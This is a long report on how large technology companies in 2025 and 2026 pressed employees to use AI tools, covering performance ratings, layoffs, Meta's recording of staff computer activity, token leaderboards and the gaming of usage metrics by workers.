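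Google denies this. In January 2025, a spokesperson told CNBC that ratings reflected individual roles and not forced distributions, according to Allwork.Space (2025). The company has since repeated that it assesses people on their own performance, level and expectations. The denial is compatible with the 2022 estimates, because a company can expect a distribution without forcing it. It is harder to reconcile with an email from John Casey, Google's vice president for compensation and benefits, announcing that managers would be able to give "Outstanding Impact" to more employees than before, as HRKatha reported. This change suggests that the number of these ratings had been limited.

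The email is evidence of a limit on high ratings, but no published company document shows that Google requires managers to give a minimum number of poor ones. The union's stronger claim is unproven, though managers who know the expected percentages may well feel pressure to match them.

Ratings help determine bonuses and stock grants. Casey's changes, which took effect in the 2026 pay cycle, were meant to reward top performers more generously. SightsIn Plus' *Google and Microsoft Tighten Performance Reviews for 2026* (2026) describes them as narrowing the rewards for average contributors. A middling rating therefore cost employees more at about the time when managers began to consider AI use. An employee in no danger of dismissal could still lose money by using the tools less than a manager wanted.

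### More work, and tools that Google chose

Nobel Barakat, the Google engineer whose colleagues were working longer days to avoid a sudden poor rating, also told Business Insider, "I see worried people, grateful to still have a job," as Quartz reported. He didn't say how many colleagues he meant, but his impression fits a workplace where employees know that ratings matter and can't be sure what will earn a good one. Some of Google's leaders also wanted employees to work long hours. Brin told AI staff in a 2025 memo that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot", according to Ma (2025), in *Sergey Brin told Google's AI staff that working 60 hours a week*.

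Dan Freedman made two complaints when he described a "vice from both sides", and the evidence for them differs. The first, that Google wanted more work from its engineers, matches what Pichai and Saluzzo said in July 2025. Freedman told Bansal that this kind of pressure had doubled conversations about organising at Google within a year.

His second complaint, that the tools don't work, is much harder to assess because he did not name a tool or a task. Google restricts staff to AI systems it has approved, partly to protect confidential information. Engineers have had coding assistants called Cider and Goose, and employees in other jobs have a version of Gemini trained on company documents. Staff who sell cloud services can rehearse a pitch with an AI avatar from the software company Yoodli. Freedman and his colleagues had fewer alternatives when a tool performed badly than engineers at companies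 that offer several outside products.

Some people at Google agreed that the company's coding tools were behind. The Decoder reported that Google's researchers considered Anthropic's tools better, and that this was one reason the company formed a special team to improve Gemini's programming. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) reported that leaders were anxious about the same gap that April. Google was pressing engineers to rely on its tools while its leaders worried about how good they were, which makes Freedman's frustration easier to understand. This doesn't prove him right, because a tool can be worse than a rival's and still save time.

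That month, Steve Yegge, a software engineer and blogger, wrote that a friend who was a director at Google had described its AI adoption as ordinary. He said that about 20% of its engineers used agents heavily, 20% refused outright and 60% used simpler chat tools (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Addy Osmani replied on Google's behalf that more than 40,000 of its software engineers used AI agents for coding every week. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the post "completely false" and suggested that Yegge's friend "do some actual work".

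Osmani's figure shows that a large number of engineers used the tools, but not how many refused or how useful the rest found them. Yegge's percentages came from one conversation. He later wrote that other Google employees who feared exposure had contacted him anonymously to support his account, but nobody else can check those messages. Still, Hassabis's response was unlikely to encourage employees to raise doubts about the tools openly.

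### Employees who welcomed the tools

Some Google employees liked working with AI, though most of the public evidence comes from the company or its managers. *Google leaders including Demis Hassabis push back*, a report on the argument with Yegge, includes current employees among those who defended Google's tools. A Google blog post gives 14 examples of how staff use AI and describes AI as a partner that frees people for the most "innovative, strategic and fulfilling" parts of their jobs. Because Google sells AI, it would probably not publish disappointing examples as well.

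Saluzzo said that by July 2025, half of the employees with access to Cider used it every week. Google had not yet acknowledged that AI use could affect evaluations, so fear of a poor rating probably explains less of this use than of later use. The other half did not use Cider weekly, despite encouragement from the top of the company.

Google also says that some of the push came from employees. Leaked documents describe Project EAT, an effort in the unit that runs its data centres and chips to create an "AI-powered workplace" with standard tools across teams. In *Google's Project EAT Aims to Boost Productivity in an AI-Powered Workplace*, Munene reports that a spokesperson told Business Insider the project began as a grassroots effort and had already produced tools for wider use. That is plausible, since engineers often build tools they want. But according to the documents, a senior Google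 executive, Amin Vahdat, leads the project, and colleagues who must use a tool may feel differently about it than the volunteers who enjoyed it.

### Job cuts at a profitable company

Google's employees heard these messages after more than two years of layoffs. In January 2023, Alphabet announced it would cut about 12,000 jobs, more than 6% of its workforce (Fortune, 2023). Pichai took full responsibility and told staff that the company had hired for a "different economic reality" (Fortune, 2023). The union's campaign page puts that year's cuts at 20,000, but Google's own figure is 12,000.

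The timing of the layoffs alarmed people because two months earlier Google had asked managers to identify 6% of staff as low performers. But Efrati and Victor's *Google Laid Off High Performers and Earners* reported that those dismissed included people with high ratings and managers paid between $500,000 and $1 million a year. Brain, one of Google's AI research labs, largely escaped the layoffs. A good rating may have helped, but it did not guarantee a job, so Barakat's colleagues could have been working longer days for protection that Google had never promised.

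Google then made smaller rounds of cuts. In January 2024, it laid off hundreds of people in engineering, hardware and the Google Assistant voice service, according to Tech.co's *Alphabet Spells Out Job Cuts for Google Cloud Workers*. TechSpot dates a very similar round to January 2026, which is probably a mistake. In the summer of 2025, Google removed more than a third of the managers who oversaw small teams. That year it also dismissed over 200 contractors who worked on its AI products, amid disputes about their pay and conditions. In October, it laid off about 100 people in its cloud business, according to *Google Layoffs* on the tracking site LayoffCheck.

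In late spring 2026, Google cut more jobs in its cloud business, including in its Threat Intelligence Group, which researches hacking, and at the security firm Mandiant. Google did not say how many jobs it cut, People Matters reported.

Estimates of Google's total layoffs in 2026 vary widely. *Google Layoffs 2026* (2026), by the recruitment firm KORE1, estimates that 1,500 to 3,000 or more engineers had been displaced by late April, a range that KQED attributed to TechCrunch. KORE1 has a commercial interest in a large supply of engineers. LayoffTracker's *Google layoffs in 2026* (2026) counts only 129 affected workers, based on the notices that American employers must file before larger layoffs. This count is almost certainly too low, because small cuts spread over many teams may not require a notice.

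TechSpot's total of more than 14,000 since the start of 2023 leaves about 2,000 for all the rounds after the first, so the upper end of KORE1's estimate looks too high unless TechSpot missed many departures. Some employees may have left after poor ratings without appearing in any count of layoffs. If so, the lack of a reliable total would add to the insecurity, because colleagues would see people leave without knowing whether a larger cut was under way.

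Alphabet could afford to keep more of these people. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 22% to $109.9 billion and its operating income rose 30% to $39.7 billion, TechSpot reported. Those profits make it hard to attribute the later cuts to financial trouble, though they don't prove that every job was still needed. In 2025, the company also raised its planned capital spending for the year from $75 billion to $85 billion, mostly for AI infrastructure.

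Google cited a need to move resources towards growth areas, particularly AI, in at least one instance during the 2026 cloud cuts, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Is Quietly Laying Off Employees From Its Cloud Division*. That reason concerns where Google wants to spend money, and it could be true even if AI tools saved its engineers no time. Google has not said that AI took over the work of the employees it dismissed. Pichai's remarks in July 2025 went further by presenting productivity from AI as an alternative to hiring. Employees who heard them had reason to expect fewer new colleagues, but he did not announce that AI would replace existing staff.

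### Why visa holders had more to lose

A layoff can end a work visa holder's right to live in the United States as well as their salary. The H-1B, the industry's main visa for skilled workers, depends on an employer's sponsorship. After the job ends, the holder generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave, and their family may have to move with them. Lump-sum severance does not extend this period, which is why the petition included a request for severance as leave.

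The same rule makes it risky to resign. An American engineer who dislikes the pressure to use AI can quit and live on savings while looking for work, but an engineer on an H-1B needs a new sponsor almost immediately. An H-1B engineer who accepted even a generous offer to leave voluntarily would face the same deadline. The safest response to a manager who wants more AI use is therefore to comply, even if the engineer dislikes the tools.

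Stronger labour protections in Europe slowed Google's layoffs there. Fortune reported that some American staff lost their jobs immediately in January 2023, while workers in Switzerland learned only in March which of them Google would dismiss, and walked out in protest. Visa holders in Mountain View had no such delay, and they could not stay in the country while they waited for a better job.

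## What did Meta ask of its employees?

Google let its managers decide how much AI use was enough. Meta, the Menlo Park company that owns Facebook and Instagram, stated its expectations more openly and asked for more. It had roughly 79,000 employees at the end of 2025, Fortune (2026) reported, and about 78,000 the following spring. In the first half of 2026, Meta judged employees partly on their use of AI and began recording its American staff at their computers. It also moved thousands of people into AI work and laid off about one employee in ten. By September it had stopped the recording and changed its review criteria.

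### AI use as a "core expectation"

In 2025, Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" the following year. In January 2026, Meta changed its review system to offer its highest performers bonuses of around 200%, Fortune reported that April. Gale said Meta was moving towards an "AI-native future" and wanted to recognise people who helped it get there faster. eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* reports that AI use came to influence promotions as well as bonuses. Managers had guidelines for assessing how well employees used the company's internal AI tools.

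An engineer who used AI once in a month, to find a serious fault, could claim a good deal of "impact". But a manager can see how often someone uses a tool much more easily than what the tool contributed. According to *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026), Meta in practice looked at how much people used chatbots and agents. Gizmodo quoted a similar account by the journalist Kevin Roose, who said that Meta was rewarding heavy users and "chastening those who don't" use the tools much. Meta disputes this and maintains that it has always evaluated people on their contributions.

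Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had a commercial reason for wanting staff to use AI. He told investors that "a single very talented person" could now complete projects that used to need big teams. Employees who heard this could infer that Meta might need fewer of them.

### What the Model Capability Initiative recorded

In April, Meta told staff about its recording programme, the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). The software captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on the work computers of US-based employees, and took occasional snapshots of their screens, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. It ran only in certain applications, including Gmail. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, suggested that anyone with concerns avoid checking personal email on a work computer.

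Meta wanted the recordings to build agents that could operate a computer as a person does. In its internal announcement, quoted in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), Meta said that AI models were good at research and coding but still weak at basics such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Recordings of office staff capture details that manuals leave out, such as how someone opens a menu, picks the wrong item and goes back.

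Such data are scarce. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence team, said in 2024 that there was "no pool of really valuable agent data" and that developers would have to produce it. He was then running Scale AI, which sold training data, so he had an interest in describing a shortage. Still, Platformer reported that other companies were also looking for new data because they had already used most of the accessible text.

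Meta said it would not use the data in performance reviews and had safeguards for "sensitive content". heise's *After protests* reports the company's assurance that strict controls allowed only a few engineers to see the raw data. Bosworth told staff the project had completed a privacy review. When an employee asked about opting out, he replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop."

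According to heise, some employees avoided the software by repeatedly ignoring its request for consent, while others disabled it in their device settings. Bosworth had already ruled out refusal, so it is hard to see what Meta gained by asking for consent.

Privacy law and worker protections kept Meta from installing the software in Europe, but the programme still collected Europeans' data. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reported that MCI was collecting substantially more of this data than Meta had publicly acknowledged. Recording only American computers could not have excluded it, because an American employee's screen can easily show a message from a colleague in Dublin.

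### Why two demands felt like one

The two demands did not always affect the same people. MCI would still have recorded the keystrokes of a Meta accountant who never opened a chatbot, while an engineer in London could be reviewed on AI use without being recorded. The demands also needed different remedies, since a right to opt out of MCI would not have helped someone whose manager wanted more AI use, and dropping AI use from reviews would not have stopped the recording.

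Employees nevertheless had good reasons to treat Meta's rewards for adopting AI and its recording of their work to improve AI as one policy. Bosworth led Meta's AI transformation and also answered employees' questions about MCI. In a memo, he described a future in which agents would "primarily do the work" while employees would "direct, review and help them improve". Using an agent and training it would then be parts of the same job, and both of Meta's measures led towards that future.

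A person who had recently left Meta told the BBC that the tracking was "just the latest way they're shoving AI down everyone's throat", according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. The remark describes MCI only loosely, but it shows how the programme felt to someone who had already experienced a push to use AI.

News of the recording came out in the same week that Meta confirmed it would lay off 10% of its workforce, and many employees concluded that they were training their replacements. Meta said it was developing a product, and that agents meant to help people with everyday tasks needed "real examples" of how people use computers. Both accounts could be true, because an agent that can handle everyday tasks for Meta's customers could probably do some of the same tasks in its offices.

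### The petition and the union drive

On May 12, employees in at least five US offices posted flyers inviting colleagues to sign a petition against MCI. They put the flyers in meeting rooms, on vending machines and in restrooms, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta employees protest tracking software as layoffs loom* (2026). On one flyer, the organisers asked whether people wanted to work at an "Employee Data Extraction Factory". They also cited the US law that protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions.

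The petition had more than 1,500 signatures within weeks, over 1,600 by mid-June and eventually more than 1,800, a little over 2% of Meta's workforce. About the same share of Google's workforce signed the job-security petition there, but that took a year and a half rather than months. Support among the Meta employees affected was probably higher than 2%, because MCI recorded only staff in the United States.

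Signatories had practical objections as well as principled ones. Employees worried that the software would capture passwords, credit card details and immigration documents, and complained that it drained their laptop batteries. The risk to immigration documents matters a good deal because the industry employs so many visa holders. None of these complaints depends on what AI might do to their jobs, so the number of signatures doesn't measure how many people feared replacement.

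In Britain, Meta employees began a union drive with United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), a branch of the Communication Workers Union. One London organiser, who spoke to Bansal anonymously, changed their name on internal platforms to "Union Rep" and started asking colleagues what they wanted to do. The organiser believed 500 members would be enough for recognition and hoped to sign up thousands eventually. By June the drive was a few weeks old and had "a good number of sign ups", a description too vague to show how many people had joined.

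MCI covered only US-based staff, so it presumably did not record the organiser. The organiser still listed "invasive monitoring" among their reasons, along with a lack of respect and having to train "questionable models". Tech Newsday reported the union's broader argument that employees were bearing the burden of Meta's aggressive AI investments through job cuts and monitoring.

### The "Draft"

Meta also moved employees directly into AI work. Early in 2026 it created a division, Applied AI, to train models and bring the company's research into its products more quickly. Workers called the transfers the "Draft" because many of them had no choice. The Free Press Journal's *'Most People Find The Work Soul-Crushing'* counted 6,500 engineers and product managers in the group in June. *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) gives roughly 7,000, including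 former managers.

Many of the transferred engineers wrote software puzzles for use as training data and called the work rote in internal posts. Others described it as data labelling, which means marking up examples for a model to learn from. Technology companies had long paid contractors to do this. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, estimated that Meta had reassigned 20% to 30% of its software engineers to such work with almost no notice, and described a wave of resignations. If he is right, the Draft affected engineers much more than the company's overall figures suggest.

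Meta's reason was much the same as for MCI, in that it needed training data it could not find elsewhere. MCI collected examples while employees did their usual jobs, whereas under the Draft, producing examples became their job. There was a case for using experienced engineers because they can write harder and better puzzles than most contractors, but that case is weaker if they are unhappy enough to leave.

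Employees who joined the group were reportedly promised that they would be spared in the May layoffs, but some found little comfort in this. One worker wrote in an internal chat that Bansal saw, "Getting drafted, can I switch with someone getting laid off instead?"

### The layoffs of May 20

In March, Reuters reported that Meta was planning to lay off 20% or more of its workforce. The company dismissed the report as "speculative reporting about theoretical approaches". In April it confirmed that it would cut about 8,000 people, 10% of its workforce, and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. Meta carried out the layoffs on May 20 and moved thousands of people into AI roles the same week.

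Meta said it was cutting jobs for efficiency. The cuts would help offset its spending on AI infrastructure, which it planned would reach up to $135 billion that year. Tronco reported that they fell disproportionately on managers because Meta also wanted simpler reporting lines. Meta made the cuts even though its revenue had risen 22% to $201 billion in 2025. Like Google, it justified them by its spending plans, not by work that AI had already taken over.

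Meta's private plans had gone much further. In August, Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) described Project OT (Organisation Transformation), which Zuckerberg and his senior executives had devised in January. AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller "talent-dense" groups would supervise it. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. They planned layoffs for May and November, which a human-resources executive projected would together at least match the cuts of around 25% three years earlier.

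Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave on the night of May 19, hours before the first wave. Reuters could not establish why, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026). Possible reasons include the open revolt among employees, investors' questions about the spending, and internal data suggesting that the agents were not delivering the productivity gains Meta had hoped for.

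Meta confirmed that the project existed and that some scenarios involved cuts of 60%. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* reported that Meta told Reuters these scenarios applied only to certain teams, that moving people to other work was always an option and that it never intended to cut 60% of the company. Meta also said the project aimed to cut costs, redesign teams and shift staff into priorities such as producing training data. By Meta's own account, the layoffs and the Draft were therefore part of one plan, as employees had guessed in the spring without seeing the documents.

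In July, 26 employees sued Meta over the May layoffs. They allege that the company's use of internal AI systems and activity-monitoring data disproportionately selected people on medical, parental or family leave. According to Cornelißen, they argue that someone who is away from work cannot build a record of AI use. Meta denies the allegations and has said that performance ratings and promotions "were and are made by people, not AI". If the plaintiffs are right, low AI use put people's jobs at risk even when they had no opportunity to use the tools.

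### What executives said about morale

Meta made its first concession on June 2, when it told staff that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and that some could request exemptions, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). It also promised stronger privacy protections. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, acknowledged in a memo that staff were concerned about privacy and wanted more control, TechCentral.ie reported. He added that his team had reduced the software's effect on laptops.

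The pause button addressed the practical complaints fairly well, since employees could switch off the recording to fill in a tax form or write to an immigration lawyer. It did little for people who objected to training AI models with their work, because the recording resumed after half an hour. The petition's supporters kept demanding that Meta "scrap MCI entirely, immediately, forever".

Bosworth said on an internal call that morale was probably near its worst in his 20 years at Meta, according to HR Tech Feed's *Meta’s Record Quarter Has a People Problem*. "The vibes are off," he said, comparing morale to the period of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when it emerged that a political consultancy had harvested Facebook users' data. In Meta's own staff survey, the share of favourable responses fell from 74% to 55% in the first half of the year.

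That June an employee disrupted a livestreamed Applied AI meeting with an expletive-filled outburst. Around the same time, Zuckerberg wrote to staff that "we've made mistakes and will almost certainly make more", according to *Tell Him He's A Piece Of Shit*, an account of the meeting. He said he was trying to provide as much stability as possible and did not expect further companywide layoffs in 2026. He did not rule out cuts in particular teams, or larger ones in 2027.

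Bosworth also admitted that leaders had done "an atrocious job explaining the vision", which implies that employees would have been happier if they had understood the plan better. But he had explained clearly enough in his April memo that agents would do most of the work and people would supervise them. Employees who signed the petition seem to have understood this and disliked it. More explanation might have reassured people about what MCI did with their email, but it was unlikely to satisfy those who found the puzzles dull or objected to the loss of 8,000 jobs.

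### MCI since June

Meta halted MCI on June 22, less than three weeks after introducing the pause button, because everyone at the company could access data the programme had collected. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reported that the data included private conversations, transcriptions and performance data. HR Brew reported that one employee's tax and medical records were also exposed. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data and that it was pausing the programme while it investigated.

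The exposure contradicted the assurance that only a few engineers could see the raw data. It also showed that employees had been right to worry about sensitive documents. The petition probably helped win the June 2 concessions, but the security failure was the immediate reason for halting MCI, so headlines that credit the protests with stopping it overstate their effect.

In mid-September the programme was still on hold. Business Standard reported that Meta described it as suspended, not cancelled, and indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. Optional participation would be a change from Bosworth's position in April. Meta has not said what it did with the recordings it already had, or whether it used them to train a model.

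Meta also partly reversed the Draft. It let some reassigned engineers return to their previous teams, and by September it was asking people in Applied AI whether they wanted to become managers again.

### AI use in reviews since June

Meta later changed how it treated AI use in performance reviews. In June, Bosworth wrote to staff, "Nobody should be using AI tools just for the sake of using them." On September 1, executives Maher Saba and Santosh Janardhan told engineers that Meta "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact", according to 观点新媒体's *Meta调整AI绩效考核标准 取消Token使用量指标* (2026). Cornelißen reported that new review guidance dropped "usage of AI" as a criterion and stated that good results "can be supported by AI or other means".

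Meta called this a clarification. Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told WIRED that the company had always evaluated people on their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in evaluations. He may be right about the labels, but Meta could only have removed AI use from its criteria if it had been one of them, and Gale had announced the previous year that AI-driven impact would count. Some employees told WIRED that the change was subtle but welcome, because they no longer felt pressure to use AI where it made no sense.

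By then Meta had less need for the requirement. Saba and Janardhan wrote that engineers made 93% of code changes with the help of AI agents. Meta also had good reason to stop rewarding employees for using more AI, because the cost had become a problem. In June it had warned roughly 6,000 employees that its internal AI bill was running into billions of dollars.

Some pressure remains. While changing the guidance, Meta was also encouraging staff to try Hatch, an internal agent that works on its own in a browser and other applications. Using it is voluntary, but employees told WIRED they assumed management still wanted to see them handle AI tools well. Cornelißen reported that some hesitated to connect Hatch to their private email or calendars, and that some feared more layoffs would follow if the agent succeeded.

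## What happens when AI use is counted and rated?

Meta stopped using token counts to evaluate engineers in September 2026. Earlier that year, the counts had been among hundreds of indicators in its performance system, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (2026), in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准*. Amazon, Microsoft, Salesforce and Shopify also counted their employees' AI use. Such counts take little effort because the software already logs every request. But some employees who knew about the counts raised theirs without doing anything more useful.

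### What the common metrics record

A usage metric is a count of how much an employee uses AI tools. Four are common:

| Usage metric | What it records | What it misses | How to inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active days | Days on which someone used a tool at least once | How much they used it, and for what | Send one prompt every morning |
| Tokens | Text that went to and from the AI model | Whether anything came of it | Leave an agent running on a pointless task |
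| Accepted suggestions | How often a programmer keeps code that the tool offers | Whether the code survives testing and later edits | Accept everything, then rewrite it |
| Share of code written with AI | The part of new code that came from a tool | Design, review and whether anyone needed the code | Generate long, repetitive code |

If a company counts active days, an employee who has sent one pointless prompt gains nothing from sending another that day, but if it counts tokens, a competitive employee can always use more. The share of code written with AI depends on how the employer measures it. If an engineer accepts ten generated lines and rewrites six, a company could count either ten lines or four. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026), a paper on working with AI agents, cautions that acceptance rates and generated lines reveal little about whether speed, quality or stability has improved.

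### One bug fix, two token counts

AI companies bill usage in tokens, which are units of text. Fortune, citing OpenAI, reports that a token is about four characters and that a prompt of one or two sentences is about 30 tokens. Agents use far more because at every step they resend the conversation so far and the files they have read to the model.

Suppose two engineers, Maya and Leo, each use an agent to fix the same bug. Maya knows which file contains the bug and directs her agent to it. The agent takes 10 steps and sends 20,000 tokens at each step, or 200,000 in total. Leo asks his agent to search the whole project, which takes 25 steps at an average of 80,000 tokens each, or 2 million in total. Both engineers end up with the same 12 changed lines, about 150 tokens.

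Both engineers have one active day and one finished change, written entirely with AI. But Leo tops a token leaderboard with 2 million, ten times Maya's total, and a colleague who fixed the fault by hand in five minutes comes last with zero. Leo's total would be the same whether he had a good reason for the search, such as learning unfamiliar code, or let the agent search aimlessly.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) compared the token use and commits (saved changes to shared code) of 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains over five weeks. Within groups of weeks with similar numbers of commits, engineers at the 90th percentile of token use used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as those at the 10th. JetBrains had set no target for token use.

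Commits are an imperfect measure too, since they leave out design and code review. In a survey at the company, technical staff reported using agents for something besides coding in 89% of their responses, so some of the extra tokens probably went to useful work that commits don't record. But token counts don't distinguish that work from waste. An engineer who used twice as many tokens in one week as in another tended to make only about 10% more commits.

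The bottom of the ranking is no more reliable. Another 178 JetBrains engineers had no recorded token use, although some may have used chatbots that the company's system didn't meter. In the seven weeks before the token records began, these 178 had made a median of 65 commits, compared with 52 for the recorded users. The difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that people who avoid agents are weak engineers.

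Any threshold for "enough" use is arbitrary. In the argument over AI adoption at Google, the company counted engineers who used agents each week, while its critic Steve Yegge set the threshold at four million tokens a day. Agarwal and colleagues note that both could be right, because a minority of users accounts for most of the tokens. At JetBrains, the heaviest third of users accounted for 79%. Engineers also used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits in weeks when they worked with a newly released model, so they could cross a threshold just by switching models.

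### Why a rating quota leaves nobody safe

Once AI use affects ratings, someone can lose money or a job because of an unreliable count. A rating quota adds another problem because it fixes the number of low ratings in advance.

In a hypothetical team of 20, a 10% quota requires the manager to rate two people low. The manager scores everyone's work and adds 10 points for anyone who uses AI enough. Asha's work scores 60, Ben's 62, Carla's 64 and Dev's 66. The other 16 engineers score at least 70. A second team has the same scores but no quota, and its manager gives a low rating only to people whose final score is below 65.

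| Who gets the 10 points | Low ratings with the quota | Low ratings without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because AI use doesn't count | Asha and Ben | Asha, Ben and Carla |
| Everyone except Carla and Dev | Carla and Dev | Carla |
| Everyone | Asha and Ben | Nobody |

Under the quota, two people get a low rating no matter how many of the team use AI tools. While Carla and Dev hold out, Asha and Ben overtake them without doing better work. Once Carla and Dev give in, all 20 people have the same bonus, and Asha and Ben are back at the bottom. Dev still can't stop using the tools, because without the extra points he would have the lowest score on the team.

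On the team without a quota, compliance protects people, at least until the employer raises the standard. Having no quota isn't always more lenient, since three people fall short when AI use doesn't count. It is also still unfair in one way, because Asha passes because of her AI use even though her work is the same as before.

The pressure is greater still if employees have to use more AI than their colleagues. Gergely reported in April 2026 that many Salesforce developers looked up what their peers spent on tokens and aimed slightly above the average. They can't all succeed, and each attempt raises the average for everyone else. Managers seldom apply a formula as rigid as the one in the example, and Google denies that it forces ratings into a distribution. But employees who suspect a quota still have reason to act as if there is one.

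### Leaderboards and spending targets

In 2025, Shopify built the first token leaderboard that Gergely knew of. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, celebrated the heaviest users and asked them what they were building. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" because it didn't want people competing for the top spot.

At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models. It listed the top 250 users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Employees used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Gergely calculated that this would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, though Meta probably paid much less. The Decoder reported that some staff left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard went down two days after the press revealed it.

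Microsoft had a similar dashboard from January 2026. Some of its most senior engineers were in the top five, although people at that level had generally written little code, and vice presidents who spent most of the day in meetings made the top 20. A more junior engineer there admitted to Gergely that they inflated their own figures. They asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, had it prototype features they meant to throw away, and gave it tasks they could have done faster by hand. The engineer was fairly new and worried about job security, and did this only to avoid being seen as someone who "uses too little AI".

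Salesforce went further by setting a minimum, according to an engineer who spoke to Gergely. A widget on the engineer's computer showed expected spending of at least $100 on the coding tool Claude Code and $70 on another, Cursor. Developers reached these minimums by asking the tools for projects unrelated to their jobs. If the account is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the company's statement in July that usage would naturally vary between teams.

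Some executives publicly encouraged heavy spending on AI. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process AI tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

Amazon's leaderboard, Kirorank, scored employees on their activity in Kiro, the company's AI coding platform. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) reported that top users could earn badges. Several employees told 404 Media that they had cheated, and one had done so after management told them they weren't using AI enough. Amazon had said usage statistics would not affect evaluations, but Tom's Hardware reported that multiple employees believed managers were watching the statistics anyway.

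According to a company spokesperson, a group of employees created Kirorank as an informal tracker. Some of the pressure at Amazon and Meta therefore came from colleagues who enjoyed the competition, though one employee's manager had also complained about low use.

### How much of the use was for show?

Some workers have admitted to reporters that they practice "tokenmaxxing", the industry's word for running up AI use for its own sake, but their accounts don't show how many of their colleagues do the same. The best measurement comes from the medical-device company in China that required staff to send its AI assistant 200 queries a month. Gong and colleagues could read every query. The company warned employees who missed the target and fined repeat offenders 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

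Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and only 5% sent more than 220. Activity surged before the monthly deadline. Of all queries, 31% were either exact repeats or unrelated to work. Repeats clustered near the deadline and became less common when the company lowered the target, though some may have been honest attempts to get a better answer.

Headquarters halved the target after three months, but some branches kept enforcing the old one, so the researchers could compare the two groups. Where the target fell, employees sent about 30% fewer queries, and repeated or off-task queries made up roughly 90% of the drop. The number of useful queries hardly changed. Sales per salesperson rose by 7%, though that estimate comes from only eight branches.

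The 31% figure can't be applied to Meta or Amazon because their tools and penalties were different. The original target did have some success. Only 14.8% of employees had tried the assistant in its first month, when it was voluntary, but 46% had tried it a month after the mandate began.

### Why companies withdrew the counts

Amazon shut down its Kirorank leaderboard at the end of May 2026, announcing internally that it had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, gave staff a different explanation, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. He said the leaderboard began with "good intentions" but had cost Amazon money because employees inflated their AI use.

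Both the Amazon and Meta cases fit Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." which Fortune (2026) quoted in its account of the gaming. Employers had worried that staff were using too little AI, but its cost gave them a more immediate reason to lose interest in high token counts. Fortune (2026) reported that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped employees' spending. Microsoft also introduced limits and told engineers that maximising AI use was not its goal, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*.

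A spending cap doesn't necessarily end the pressure to use AI. For a time, Salesforce's engineers faced both a maximum and an expected minimum. Amazon kept its 80% target for weekly use and adopted another measure, "normalised deployments", which the Miami Herald describes as a count of AI-assisted code that ships. Running an agent on a pointless task would no longer raise an engineer's count, but splitting one change into several might. Code written by hand presumably still doesn't count.

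### What managers want the figures for

Amazon's engineering leaders defended their use of such figures in a memo that October. They called token counts and similar metrics "deeply flawed" but argued that the results they care about can take a long time to appear and are hard to attribute to one cause. They wrote that, in the meantime, the counts had correlated well with output and the teams that had embraced AI most were delivering more. That may be true, but strong teams may also adopt new tools sooner. Amazon's measures of output include the number of code changes, which AI can increase even if customers don't benefit.

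Managers also need to find people who could use help. The memo advised them to look at the lowest tenth of AI use to learn why it was low, and at the highest tenth to check that delivery had risen to match. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes this as comparing individuals within a team, while *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) describes it as comparing teams. The difference matters to employees because a manager who sees a low figure for a whole team is more likely to look for a missing tool or an unsuitable task than for a person to blame.

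The memo sensibly tells engineers with low figures that if the tools don't benefit their work, that is "a finding, not a failing", and they should explain why to their manager. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, presented the guidance as putting outcomes ahead of the choice of tool. But Amazon also told engineers that it was appropriate to consider the metrics when thinking about their careers. Because the memo left open whether formal reviews use the metrics, as Tilo noted, a cautious engineer would probably keep their figures up.

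The strongest reason to count AI use is to manage spending. A company with thousands of coding licences needs to know how many go unused, and it can't set a budget without knowing what its teams spend. Agarwal and colleagues found that ranking engineers by spending gave quite consistent results with five-week totals, but much less consistent results with single weeks. Past use over the longer period is therefore a reasonable guide to who will need the most budget.

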